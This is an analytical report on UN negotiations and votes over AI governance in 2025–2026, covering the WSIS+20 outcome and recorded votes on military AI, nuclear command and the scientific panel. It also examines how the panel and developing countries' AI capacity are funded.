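At least seven other governments entered reservations or dissociated themselves from parts of the text that afternoon, and the Group of 77 and China recorded a long list of complaints. Speaking for the group, Iraq regretted above all that the outcome did not mention "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from environmental diplomacy under which all states share a problem but richer ones carry more of the burden. India called the omission "a dangerous precedent" that it would oppose in future negotiations. The group also wanted stronger commitments on finance and had asked unsuccessfully for UN reporting on how automation and AI affect employment.

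The brokers could not have satisfied both the group and Washington. Iraq said the text lacked a clear approach to misinformation, while the United States and Argentina objected to any mention of the subject. The group found the wording on unilateral sanctions diluted, but the United States and Ukraine defended sanctions as legitimate.

Iran's dissociation was about as sweeping as the American one. It covered the section on human rights and three paragraphs that refer to gender-based violence or sexual and reproductive health. Iran added that it was not committed to anything that contradicted its national priorities, and singled out the request that governments refrain from internet shutdowns. Saudi Arabia entered reservations on the same three paragraphs and objected to the term "community networks", which it said had no agreed international definition. Russia distanced itself from wording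 on "information integrity".

Argentina came closest to the US position. It distanced itself from the Compact, the Pact for the Future, the UN's 2030 development agenda and the wording on gender, and rejected any governance that limits sovereignty. But of the governments that explained their positions in that session, only the United States mentioned the Panel by name. India joined the consensus. It described the gains as limited but said the AI fellowship and research programs "could be a game-changer" for developing countries.

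The Group of 77, India, Israel and Iran also complained that the final stage had not been transparent. Delegations received rev3 at eight in the evening on 11 December and rev4 two days later, and the text changed again before the 17th. Under rev4, the Forum would have worked on "a segment" for dialogue among governments, which the Group of 77 wanted. The adopted text mentions only "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders", and the group protested that the language had been weakened. Janina and Lokaale kept the consensus but lost some goodwill among the developing countries that usually support UN work on AI.

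### What Albania and Kenya secured

Their main achievement was making the Internet Governance Forum a permanent UN forum. Previously, governments renewed its mandate for a fixed period, and voluntary contributions largely funded it. The resolution gives it a continuing secretariat in the Department of Economic and Social Affairs and promises "appropriate staffing and resources". Under the rev2 and rev3 drafts, its funding would have been a mix of core UN money and donations. The adopted text drops that mix and invites the Secretary-General to propose sustainable funding.

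Before the adoption, the UN Secretariat read out a statement of costs, which Digital Watch transcribed. Its four amounts total $1,429,100. Of this, $1,266,400 is for the Department of Economic and Social Affairs, including six posts: a director, three other professional staff and two general service staff. Conference services receive $153,200, and the remaining $9,500 is for communications and the UN's Geneva office.

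The money covers only 2026. The Secretariat said it would present the costs for later years in the budgets proposed for those years. It warned that it could carry out the work only if it had enough cash, and the UN was already short of it. The statement assigns the whole sum to two paragraphs about the Forum, so none of it pays for AI work.

The AI fellowship therefore came without money, but the passage on it was the only one on AI that grew stronger in the last week of the talks, despite the American reservation. Rev3 had only encouraged UN agencies to set up a research fellowship and some training for officials, "within existing mandates and resources". In rev4 and the adopted text, the Assembly calls upon the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI to map the UN's existing training and look for gaps. The group is to address them through, among other things, a fellowship for government officials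 and research programs, and to report to the first Dialogue in 2026. The explicit limit on resources is gone, but the agencies still have to draw on "existing United Nations system-wide capacities".

Developing countries did less well on finance. Rev2 had suggested a task force on funding digital development, which would involve development banks and other outsiders and report to the Assembly in 2026. The final text provides for an internal task force of UN agencies, which ITU's *WSIS+20 Review* lists among the resolution's new assignments. The task force must work within existing resources and report in 2027 to the Commission on Science and Technology for Development, a UN body with far fewer members than the Assembly.

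### What the dissociation changed

The US dissociation removed nothing from the resolution, which the UN General Assembly catalogue lists as adopted without a vote. The Forum is permanent regardless of the US position on the surrounding text. UN agencies still have to report on the fellowship because they take instructions from the Assembly as a whole. The Panel does not depend on this resolution.

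The dissociations affect later negotiations, above all the coming review of the Compact. If somebody there quotes what the WSIS+20 outcome says about the Panel, the United States can reply that it never agreed to that passage. Israel, which dissociated itself from the phrase about foreign occupation, openly attacked the reuse of old wording. Its delegate called "agreed language" an "overused argument" and warned that phrases repeated in UN texts have consequences outside the organization.

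The change of verb to "note" may hurt the Panel's supporters more than the dissociation, which applies only to the United States. The Assembly itself has now used "note", so any government that wants a less supportive reference to the Panel in a future text can cite it as a precedent that no member blocked.

A dissociation does not reduce a state's dues to the UN, so the United States still owes its share of the cost of the Forum's posts. But it can question the posts again whenever the Secretariat includes them in a new annual budget. It can also refuse to lend experts or give money to the AI fellowship, as it could have done without dissociating.

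The US statement of 17 December gave little warning of where American cooperation would end. The US delegate had criticized every large result of the review except the Internet Governance Forum, but Trump's withdrawal order three weeks later covered the department that runs it.

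## Recorded votes on military AI and on the Panel's members

The United States did not call a vote on the WSIS+20 outcome in December 2025, but it requested votes on two other matters and lost both by wide margins. The first was on military AI, six weeks earlier, and the second was in February 2026, on the 40 people the Secretary-General had picked for the Panel.

| Text | Stage | For | Against | Abstaining | Not in the tally |
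|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI | Committee, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | 20 |
| Military AI | Committee, 6 November 2025 | 163 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Military AI | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | 16 |
| AI in nuclear command | Committee, by 1 November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | 26 |
| AI in nuclear command | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | 22 |
| Autonomous weapons | Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | 16 |
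| The Panel's members | Assembly, 12 February 2026 | 117 | 2 | 2 | 72 |
| Russian draft on AI governance | Committee, late November 2026 | 79 | 57 | 47 | 10 |

Recorded votes are routine in the First Committee, which handles disarmament. It held them on 49 of the 63 drafts it adopted in 2025, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). The American votes on AI were also part of a wider change. Bjertén and Varella (2025), in *A New World Order Requires Bold Action*, list texts on outer space, development and the environment that had passed without a vote in recent years but that the United States opposed that autumn.

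### A three-day meeting on military AI

When South Korea and the Netherlands brought the first resolution on military AI to the committee in 2024, the United States voted for it. Only North Korea and Russia voted against it, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

The same sponsors proposed an updated text in 2025. Like its predecessor, it encourages governments to address the opportunities and challenges of military AI, including humanitarian and legal ones. The main addition was three days of informal exchanges in Geneva in 2026, open to governments, companies, academics and civil society. The UN's disarmament office would then send the committee a factual summary.

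The Dutch delegate called this a step-by-step approach and said, "We do not presume a fixed endpoint," according to the automatic record in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 25th plenary meeting* (2025). The Secretariat put the cost at $77,600, mostly for interpretation and documents, and said it would try to cover it from the existing budget.

The US delegate told the committee that the resolution "risks starting down the unwelcome and unhelpful path" toward a global regime with centralized control over AI and American warfighters. The delegate repeated the administration's objections about sovereignty and innovation, and said the United States would still discuss military AI with other countries outside the UN. On the floor, the delegate also rejected two paragraphs that treat international human rights law as relevant to the subject, an objection that does not appear in the written US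 explanation.

The charge of centralized control is as weak against a three-day meeting as it is against the Panel. Washington has a better argument in the fact that the talks are open-ended, since a government that wants no UN rules for its armed forces may prefer to object before they gain momentum. But the United States had voted for the text that started the process.

Russia objected for different reasons. Its delegate said the sponsors were promoting an "exclusively Western approach" built on the idea of "responsible use", whose criteria are not found in international humanitarian law. He accused them of exaggerating the risks and argued that AI in weapons can reduce errors and miscalculation. Russia also objected to the role given to non-governmental organizations and the vague status of the final summary. It said governments could hold the same discussion in the UN Disarmament Commission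 at no extra cost.

Several states that voted yes also had complaints. India abstained on the two paragraphs about human rights law, which it does not accept as a source of obligations in armed conflict. Mexico objected to the term "responsible use" because the UN's members had never agreed on what it meant, and regretted the resistance to clear language on human control. Egypt belonged to the core group behind the text but wanted it to give the dangers of military AI more weight than the opportunities. Russia wanted the reverse, so the sponsors could not have satisfied both.

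Opponents also asked for separate votes on individual paragraphs, which let a majority cut passages before the vote on the whole text. Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025) lists results for 14 paragraphs. All were kept, and none drew more than four votes against. The paragraph setting up the Geneva meeting's three-day format drew the most.

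The sponsors lost very few votes when the United States reversed its position. In committee they received two fewer votes in favor than in 2024, and in the full Assembly they received 167. Burundi, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States voted against. Argentina, Belarus, Iran, Nicaragua and Saudi Arabia abstained.

### Human control of nuclear command

Mexico led a more demanding text on AI in nuclear command, control and communications systems. It uses about the strongest verb available to the Assembly. In the text's first paragraph, the Assembly "demands" that "human control and oversight is maintained" over those systems until governments have eliminated nuclear weapons, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026).

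The committee approved the text by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions. Klare (2025), in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, dates both this vote and the one on military AI to 6 November, but NHK's *UN Committee Adopts Resolution to Keep Human Control of Nuclear Weapon Systems* (2025) had already reported this vote on 1 November. The full Assembly adopted the text as Resolution 80/23 by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions.

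The nine opponents were Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Six of them are among the nine states generally believed to have nuclear weapons, so Mexico won the vote comfortably but did not persuade most of the governments whose behavior it wanted to influence.

Klare connects the American vote to Trump's aim of global dominance in AI and to the technology industry's view that even mild international controls would slow development. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Britain and France also voted no even though both support UN work on civilian AI. Nuclear-armed states have long resisted instructions from the Assembly about their arsenals. In the same session, Britain, France and the United States asked for votes on many other nuclear texts, according to Reaching Critical Will.

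Bjertén and Varella, who write for a disarmament group, see "grave danger" in nuclear-armed states and some of their allies opposing the text or abstaining. A government that voted no has not accepted the Assembly's demand, but its vote does not prove that it plans to hand launch decisions to a machine. The resolution provides no way to check what any government does.

The two texts suggest how many votes a more ambitious resolution can lose. The military AI resolution, which made a modest proposal for a meeting, won 49 more votes in the Assembly than the nuclear one and had only 5 abstentions. But neither won over the United States or Russia. A sponsor that has given up on the main opponents has less reason to weaken the wording for them, though it still has to consider the governments in the middle.

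### The Geneva exchange without the United States

The meeting that the Netherlands and South Korea had secured took place on 15–17 June 2026. Experts described the military uses of AI, including automatic targeting systems. Klare (2026) reports in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* that the United States did not attend, although its forces had used one such system, Maven, to help identify targets in Iran earlier that year.

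Many participants said faster decisions leave less time for human judgment and raise the risk of escalation and civilian deaths. Participants considered measures including a binding ban on AI in targeting, a voluntary pledge to keep AI out of decisions to kill people, and exchanges of information, but did not agree on any of them. Russia firmly opposed binding rules. Most participants thought more consultations would be useful, and South Korea's ambassador, Song Si-Jin, asked governments to think about next steps before the Assembly's autumn session.

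The sponsors obtained the meeting although the United States and Russia voted against it. Of the two, only Russia attended. Other governments could compare positions there, but they could not question Washington about its use of AI in a war that had just taken place.

### The vote on the Panel's members

The Panel was in a stronger position than the military AI talks. The United States had let the resolution creating it pass, and the Panel was limited to non-military AI, so Washington could not object that it interfered with American forces. The US delegate, Lauren Lovelace, still asked for a recorded vote.

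More than 2,600 people had applied or been nominated, about 65 for each place. According to Guterres's *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, the ITU, the UN's digital technology office and UNESCO reviewed the candidates. In June 2025, the brokers had removed these three bodies from the text as the Panel's named secretariat. Guterres described the Panel's membership as geographically diverse and gender-balanced.

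Lovelace objected mainly to the mandate, saying that "AI governance is not a matter for the U.N. to dictate", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). She also complained of the "non-transparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members. According to the United Nations, she objected to the Panel "as currently constituted", which could imply that a different membership would be acceptable. But new members would not resolve her objection that the whole subject lies outside the UN's competence.

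The complaint about selection has some merit. Guterres named the reviewers and gave the number of candidates, but he did not explain in his statement how they compared the candidates or why he chose one expert over another. Governments then voted on a single list. But the United States had accepted this procedure six months earlier, and it had two nationals on the list, the maximum for any country and the same number as China. The Americans are Vipin Kumar, a specialist in data mining at the University of Minnesota, and Martha Palmer, a retired professor of linguistics from the University of Colorado. The Chinese members are Song Haitao of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang Jian, an expert in cloud computing.

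Ukraine supported the Panel but abstained because of one member, Andrei Neznamov, a Russian specialist in AI regulation and ethics. Its delegate said that Neznamov had close links with Russian institutions, including a management role at a leading state-owned bank, which raised concerns about a conflict of interest. The Assembly was voting on the whole list, so Ukraine could not reject one expert and approve the other 39. Ukraine still joined the European Union's statement welcoming the Panel, as did Israel, which had voted with the United States on military AI.

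Britain asked the Panel's members to agree on how they would write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and then to publish those rules. This would let outsiders judge how the experts work, though it would not answer the American complaint about how the UN chose them. China wanted the Panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran wanted it to listen to developing countries.

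Uruguay, speaking for the Group of 77 and China, regretted that a vote had been called "on such an important matter". Mexico also regretted the vote and praised the balance of the list. Neither proposed delaying the appointment to seek consensus. By then there was little left to negotiate, because the resolution had fixed the procedure and the United States rejected the Panel's whole purpose.

The Assembly appointed the Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. The members' terms began the same day and run until 11 February 2029. At the start of the same meeting, the Assembly had appointed an American, Paul Hanna, to the UN's Joint Inspection Unit without a vote, so Washington was still taking part in some UN appointments.

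### The 72 states missing from the count

The Panel received 117 votes in favor and two against, with two abstentions. The votes in favor were 98 percent of those cast for or against, but they came from only 61 percent of the UN's 193 members. Seventy-two members are not in the tally.

A state with no recorded vote may have been absent, chosen not to vote, or lost its vote under Article 19 of the UN Charter, which applies when a member's unpaid dues equal or exceed what it owed for the previous two full years. At the same meeting, the Assembly noted that Ghana, Togo and Saint Vincent and the Grenadines had paid enough to bring their arrears below that limit.

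Arrears probably explain only a small part of the gap. On 1 December, 180 states took part in a vote on an arms race in outer space, so at most 13 could have been barred from voting that day. More may have fallen behind in January, when another year's dues are counted, but hardly enough to account for 72.

Many of the missing states must have been developing countries. Newsday reports that Russia, China and America's European allies voted yes. If all 27 EU members and Britain did so, no more than 87 of the yes votes came from other members of the Group of 77, which has more than 130. Dozens of governments therefore did not vote for a Panel that their bloc had just supported.

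Some of the 72 states that did not vote may have wanted to avoid offending Washington, but nobody recorded their reasons. Small missions also had little reason to send somebody to vote on an appointment that everybody expected to pass. It would be wrong to count the 72 as quiet opponents or to cite the 117 votes in favour as the support of the whole UN. The Panel begins with fewer recorded votes behind it than the military AI resolution, although no government had voted against creating the Panel.

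### A majority for Russia

States other than the brokers can also pass texts by majority vote. The Russian draft that the Second Committee approved in late November 2026 supports the work of the Panel and the Dialogue and affirms the UN's role in discussions of non-military AI for development. But it won 38 fewer votes than the Panel's members had in February, and many of the Panel's supporters opposed it.

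Their objections were mainly about process. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said Russia was trying to influence a separate UN digital policy process before governments had discussed its substance, according to EconoTimes. That process was probably the coming review of the Global Digital Compact. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural. Britain said the vote showed the text lacked consensus. Mexico voted yes but asked governments to respect the mandates the Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue.

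Russia replied that the draft duplicated nothing. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, said the states supporting the draft wanted to build their digital future without being dictated to by certain countries and corporations, as Алешин (2026) reports in *Комитет Генассамблеи ООН принял предложенную Россией резолюцию по ИИ*. That argument appeals to many developing countries, whatever they think of Russia.

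The 79 to 57 vote shows the risk for Costa Rica, Spain and the other brokers of answering every American objection by saying that the majority has decided. If they do, they will find it harder to object when Russia assembles a majority for a text they dislike. The vote also shows that broad support for the Panel can split quickly when a government attaches its own agenda to it.

### Autonomous weapons, with the United States in the room

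Governments have moved more slowly on autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on these weapons, Austria and 30 co-sponsors introduced a resolution on them in 2025, and the First Committee approved it by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. The full Assembly adopted it by 164 votes to 6. The United States and Russia opposed it, while China abstained.

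That resolution urged the parties to a convention on inhumane weapons to complete the elements of a possible agreement, "with a view to future negotiations". Support was steady a year later, when 163 states backed the General Assembly's resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots, *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*).

On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules on autonomous weapons. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to write a text, but that governments did not decide whether it will be legally binding. The United States took part and had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement. Russia also resisted binding rules.

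The other governments therefore got a faster timetable than Washington wanted but had to postpone the hardest question. If the rules are voluntary, the gain may be small. Still, the states that build advanced weapons are discussing a common text, which did not happen at the June exchange on military AI.

### When a majority is enough

A majority vote gave the Panel's supporters most of what they needed, because the experts can assess published research without American permission. Two Americans serve on the Panel in a personal capacity, so their government's vote does not remove them. Waiting for consensus would have given the United States a veto. The consensus of August 2025 had not secured American cooperation either, and the United States opposed the Panel's members six months later.

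A majority is less useful when the aim is to change how powerful states or companies behave. The Assembly can ask for human control of nuclear weapons, but the governments that own them decide whether to provide it. Similarly, a panel of scientists can describe the risks of systems built by the leading AI developers, most of which are in the United States, but it cannot inspect a company or make it release unpublished test results. Companies may choose to cooperate even when their government does not, as the appeals for oversight from the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI suggest. But only governments with authority over those companies can require them to cooperate.

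The experience with autonomous weapons suggests that sponsors can use both methods. Large majorities in the Assembly kept the subject under discussion and showed how isolated the opponents were, while the Geneva talks gave those opponents a place to negotiate. It is hard to prove that the votes produced the November agreement, and the American preference for voluntary rules shaped its terms. On military AI, the Netherlands and South Korea have the majority but not yet a forum that the United States is willing to attend.

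## Paying for the Panel and for developing countries' AI capacity

The Assembly gave the Panel a mandate and 40 members, but no budget. When Guterres presented his list of experts to the press on 4 February 2026, the South African journalist Sherwin Bryce-Pease quoted the resolution's phrase "existing resources" and pointed out that the UN had none. Guterres answered that he was sure of "a lot of possibilities of finding funding", and that he expected member states to pay their dues and change the UN's financial rules (United Nations, *Secretary-General's Press Conference on the Independent International Scientific Panel on Artificial Intelligence*). Member states changed the most damaging rule in June, but in September they still owed the UN more than $6.5 billion (Hindustan Times, *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls*, 2026).

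### What "existing resources" means in practice

Under Resolution 79/325, the Panel and the Dialogue have to rely on existing UN staff. In paragraph 11, the UN General Assembly encourages governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to make voluntary contributions and disclose them publicly. The only use it specifies for the money is travel for participants from developing countries.

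UN bodies, hosts and donors therefore each cover part of the Panel's costs. UN bodies lend staff and keep paying their salaries. The department that runs the UN's meetings and translation services helped with the Panel's first report on top of its other work. The resolution sets aside no travel money for the Panel's 40 experts, who are spread across the world, so their in-person meetings depend on hosts and donors.

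The members supply the research time, which is probably the largest cost. The resolution provides no salary or fee for them, and the United Nations' *FAQ* on the Panel does not mention one. They serve as "experts on mission", a UN legal status that does not make them employees. Under its rules on conduct, they promise not to take instructions from any government.

The Panel's work is demanding for a side job. Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the Panel with the Filipino journalist Maria Ressa, told the Assembly in June that most members attended two or three meetings a week (UN Transcripts, *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing*, 2026). If each member gives the Panel one day a week, it receives the equivalent of eight full-time researchers whom someone else pays.

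A university or another employer presumably pays for most members' time. Bengio's research institute in Montreal, Mila, says several other people from its community also contributed to the first report. Four members have their main job at large American technology companies, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, by Tony Oweke, a former AI negotiator for the Group of 77. If those companies let their staff do Panel work in office hours, they subsidize it, although no technology company appears on the Panel's list of donors. An expert whose employer cannot spare the time has to do it in the evenings. Unpaid service may therefore favor members from rich institutions, even on a panel that Guterres chose for its geographical balance.

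### Twenty-one people from seven UN bodies

The preliminary report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), released on 1 July, names everyone in the Panel's secretariat. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET) does most of the coordination, and its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, coordinates the secretariat.

| UN body | People named | Their work for the Panel |
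|---|---|---|
| ODET | 9 | Coordination, fundraising, logistics, communications |
| United Nations University | 3 | Editing and drafting |
| UNESCO | 3 | Rapporteurs |
| ITU | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN human rights office | 2 | Rapporteurs |
| UN Industrial Development Organization | 1 | Rapporteur |
| Department of Peace Operations | 1 | Rapporteur |

The list gives no working hours, so the 21 people named may add up to only a few full-time jobs. Two handle fundraising and logistics, and three help with drafting. The small number of drafters may not be the problem. Diplomats and experts who met in New York in February advised that effective scientific panels rely on "a small and empowered core writing team", according to the United Nations Foundation's *Multilateral AI Diplomacy* (2026). The Panel's three drafters answer to its members on content and to their university only on administration.

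Governments had not wanted ODET to run the secretariat alone. Oweke writes that UN bodies compete for shrinking donor funds, fight over mandates and lobby governments for preferential treatment. Member states therefore looked to the wider group of agencies that work on AI. They also wanted the UN to handle only logistics and administration and leave the substance to the experts. In line with this, the FAQ describes the secretariat's role as "enabling" and the Panel's findings as not subject to UN review or approval.

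The staff list nevertheless looks much like the arrangement that negotiators dropped in June 2025. ODET, ITU and UNESCO, the three bodies whose names they removed from the text, supply 14 of the 21 people.

The Internet Governance Forum's six posts cost no more than about $211,000 each for 2026, which gives an idea of what a dedicated secretariat for the Panel would cost. A team of six would cost less than 0.04 percent of the UN's regular budget, and 21 full-time people would cost about $4.4 million at the same rate. Later years could cost more, but the total would remain a tiny share of the budget.

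The two secretariats differ mainly in who can take their staff away. The Forum keeps its posts for as long as the Assembly funds them. An agency that has lent a rapporteur to the other secretariat can ask for that person back if it has to cut its own staff, and nothing in Resolution 79/325 prevents this.

### Three governments and a foundation

The Panel thanks four donors for money or help in kind: the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain, and the Omidyar Network Fund, part of the philanthropy of eBay's founder, Pierre Omidyar. It says it could not have done its work without them, but this may be more a standard courtesy than a statement about its finances. The Internet Governance Forum's *Donors* shows that an earlier UN panel on digital cooperation used almost the same words.

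The public list that the resolution called for therefore exists, but it gives only the names of four donors. *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026) points out that the Panel published no amounts, no split between cash and services, and no conditions. Naming the donors arguably satisfies the resolution, which calls for contributions to be public but doesn't specify how much detail to give. But outsiders can't work out what the Panel cost in 2026, or whether one donor paid most of it.

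Spain made the most visible contribution when it offered to host the Panel's first in-person meeting, which took place in Madrid over three days in April 2026. The members had first met only the month before and had less than three months left to finish a report. Bengio told the Assembly that the Madrid meeting settled the report's structure and scope. The meeting also produced an editorial group, with at least one volunteer from each of the Panel's seven working groups, which took urgent decisions between full meetings.

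He called Madrid "an unequivocal success" and asked governments to keep paying for such meetings. The Panel's more than 60 online meetings cost the UN little, but its three most productive days depended on a government willing to host. The arrangement is fragile because the Panel has to find another host each time it wants to meet in person.

Spain has put more resources than the other brokers behind the text it negotiated. In May the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies opened an AI Governance for Humanity Lab in Valencia, which studies how countries govern AI and how their rules might fit together, according to the office's *News and Resources*. The lab is a separate body and does not work for the Panel. Costa Rica, Spain's partner in the negotiation, is not among the Panel's donors.

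Few other governments are on the donor list either. Of the 117 states that voted in February to appoint the Panel's members, three were on the list by July. All the government donors so far are rich American allies, and the list does not include the United States, China, Britain, France or any member of the Group of 77. The earlier panel on digital cooperation, which reported in 2019, thanked eight governments, including China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The AI Panel's list may grow, as the Panel had been at work for only four months when it published.

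### The dues the UN has not received

The Panel also depends on the UN's finances, because the UN lends it staff. The United States is assessed for 22 percent of the UN's regular budget, or about $760 million for 2026. This is the largest share of any member and the highest that the rules allow. According to Xinhua's *UN reform of budget rule is not a fix* (2026), the UN's controller, Chandramouli Ramanathan, said on 1 July that American arrears would reach about $1.8 billion by the end of the year without new payments. Human Rights Watch blames both the United States and China for the UN's financial crisis in *UN Takes Key Step to Ease Financial Crisis Fueled by US, China* (2026).

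An approved UN budget lets the Secretariat spend money, but it must still bill member states for their shares. If they pay late or not at all, it has to leave jobs empty and cancel approved activities. Until this year, an old rule made the shortage worse by requiring the UN to credit unspent funds to member states at the end of each budget period, including states in arrears. Much of that money was unspent only because the UN had never received it, so the UN was crediting states with money it did not have.

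On 30 June the Assembly suspended the rule for a four-year trial, during which the UN will return unspent money only if it has the cash. Ramanathan said the regular budget would otherwise have had to give up $420 million in January 2027. Global Issues' *UN scraps rule forcing it to repay money it never received* (2026) treats the decision as a major reform, but Ramanathan compared it to getting a leaking boat to the coast for repairs. He expected the regular budget to run out of cash by the end of August unless more dues came in. Human Rights Watch's *United Nations Funding Crisis and Human Rights* (2026) also found that severe problems remained.

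The UN got through September with strict measures to save cash. The Assembly had already set the 2026 regular budget at $3.45 billion, about 7 percent below the year before, after Guterres proposed a 15 percent cut. *The UN Cut 2,900 Jobs* (2026), an article in Foreign Policy In Focus, reports that the UN abolished some 2,900 positions on 1 January and argues that no amount of saving can make up for unpaid bills.

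In October Guterres proposed further cuts, asking the Assembly's budget committee for $3.3 billion for 2027. Global Issues' *‘Need for UN has never been greater,’ UN chief says* (2026) puts this at $40.8 million, or 1.2 percent, below the approved level for 2026. The rounded totals for the two years differ by more than that, so they may not cover exactly the same items. The plan would abolish or downgrade more posts and move staff to other cities. During the debate India complained of "unacceptably high" unpaid dues, according to The New Indian Express' *India voices concern over UN's liquidity situation in 2026* (2026). Governments were still negotiating the budget in early December.

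These cuts affect the Panel's secretariat unevenly. Nine of its 21 staff are on loan from ITU, UNESCO, UNIDO and the UN University, which have their own finances. The other 12 work for the UN Secretariat, including everyone who coordinates the Panel and raises its money. A hiring freeze at the UN Secretariat in New York is therefore more dangerous to the Panel than the loss of any single rapporteur.

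### Two ways of not paying

The Panel is short of money because the United States is withholding its UN dues, which is a separate matter from its hostility to UN work on AI. The withholding deprives the UN of money for everything from peacekeeping to translation, and the shortage would exist even if the Assembly had never created the Panel. Governments owe dues under the UN Charter, so the United States is breaking an obligation, though not one that concerns AI in particular.

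The Panel has also reported no voluntary money from the United States, which is as free to refuse as China and Britain are. The refusal follows naturally from the US vote against the Panel's members, but the Panel loses only what the United States might have given.

If the United States paid its arrears, the offices that lend the Panel staff would be safer, but the Panel would still have no budget of its own. Other governments could fix that without American help, either by donating money or by voting to create staff posts for the Panel.

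Voting for posts would give the United States a budget item it could contest every year. The regular budget now has no separate item for the Panel, because the resolution provided no new money, but a proposal for six posts would create one. The budget committee also prefers to decide by consensus, which gives the largest contributor more influence there than it had in the vote on the members. The wording about existing resources leaves the Panel short of money but keeps it out of that dispute. Britain, which complained in August 2025 about adopting the resolution without knowing its cost, might not welcome the dispute either.

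### Can a scientific panel live on gifts?

Supporters of the current arrangement can reply that a panel of this kind is cheap. It reviews published research, so it needs no laboratories or computing clusters, and its members work without a UN salary. The International Panel on Social Progress, a group of academics that also relies on outside funders, plans for a budget rising from €1.5 million to €2.5 million between 2024 and 2027, according to its *Partnership and funding*. Germany, Japan or Spain could cover a sum like that alone. They can add that the AI Panel delivered a report within five months of its appointment.

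The reply is right about the price but weaker on reliability. Ressa said the Panel's members wrote their first report, a preliminary one, in about a month and a half. They must give governments a full report in 2027 and want to publish shorter briefs in between, and Bengio spoke of setting up consultations with outside experts. In June the European Union suggested nine subjects for briefs, from children to cyber security, though Germany and Spain were the only EU members among the donors when the Panel reported in July.

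Donors can also stop giving when their attention moves elsewhere. The IPCC, the much older climate panel, has told its members that it had to appeal for contributions, reduce staff travel and freeze a post. The AI Panel's current members serve until February 2029, with no assurance of money for any year before then. A government that considers the Panel cheap could promise a modest sum for all three years, which would help it more than a larger gift for one meeting.

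The other worry is that donors will influence the science. Tucker and colleagues say they have no evidence of this, and one of them, Virginia Dignum, sat on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the Panel. But they object that outsiders have to take the Panel's independence on trust. They also find it awkward that a body warning about the concentration of AI in a few rich countries and companies relies on three high-income governments and a fund built on technology wealth.

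A donor is unlikely to dictate a paragraph to 40 scientists who work openly with one another. It could more easily influence their work by paying for a meeting or a brief on one subject and not another, or by being the donor that the fundraisers can't risk losing. The Panel has some protection against this because its members promise to take no instructions and its drafters must answer to those members. But these rules don't cover the choice of which activities get money.

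Assessed dues would not remove the danger either. The UN's crisis shows how much trouble a country that pays 22 percent of a budget can cause by withholding payment. The four Panel members employed by large technology companies also seem a more direct route for industry influence than a foundation's gift, because they help write the findings. Members must disclose their conflicts of interest, but Tucker and colleagues note that the Panel did not publish the declarations with its report.

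They propose that donors pay into a common pool instead of funding particular activities, and that the Panel publish each amount and any conditions. They also want a firewall between the Panel's scientific work and ODET, which has its own policy aims. The International Panel on Social Progress likewise spreads its funding across many institutions to prevent interference. Publishing the amounts would cost almost nothing, and the Panel could do it in its next report. Pooling is harder because some governments may give less if their money goes into a general fund and they lose the kind of visible credit Spain got for Madrid. With only three governments contributing, a pool would also do little to hide who is paying.

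The Dialogue also saves money by meeting alongside other UN events. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) supports this, both for the savings and because an audience is already there. But it warns that sharing a venue with ITU's AI summit, where industry is prominent, requires safeguards against corporate influence. It would put ODET, the office that Tucker and colleagues want to keep at a distance, in charge of those safeguards.

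### The proposed fund for developing countries

Funding the Panel is a small problem compared with funding AI capacity in the countries it is supposed to help. "Capacity-building" covers anything that lets a country use, adapt or judge AI for itself, such as training for officials and engineers, data in local languages, and access to computing power. It was the Group of 77's first priority in 2025. At the New York meeting in February 2026, participants discussing priorities for the Dialogue also strongly emphasized capacity-building and finance. The more than 40 countries that had by then taken part in early consultations consistently asked for a focus on development.

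Resolution 79/325 offered developing countries little money. Paragraph 9 encourages UN agencies, "within their respective mandates and resources", to take account of the Panel and the Dialogue when they help countries with AI. An agency with a shrinking budget can follow that advice and still provide less help than before.

The UN's advisory body on AI proposed a separate fund in *Governing AI for Humanity* in September 2024. That month governments adopted the Global Digital Compact but did not create the fund. In paragraph 63 they asked the Secretary-General for a report on "innovative voluntary financing options", as Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building* explains. Limiting the report to voluntary options ruled out adding the cost to governments' UN dues.

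Guterres delivered the report in the summer of 2025. Its goal is for every country to have a "minimum irreducible AI capacity", meaning a basic level of ability. Its financing options take up the advisory body's proposal for a global fund, and the United Nations describes them as complementary to existing UN funds. In September 2025 Guterres asked the Security Council to support these options.

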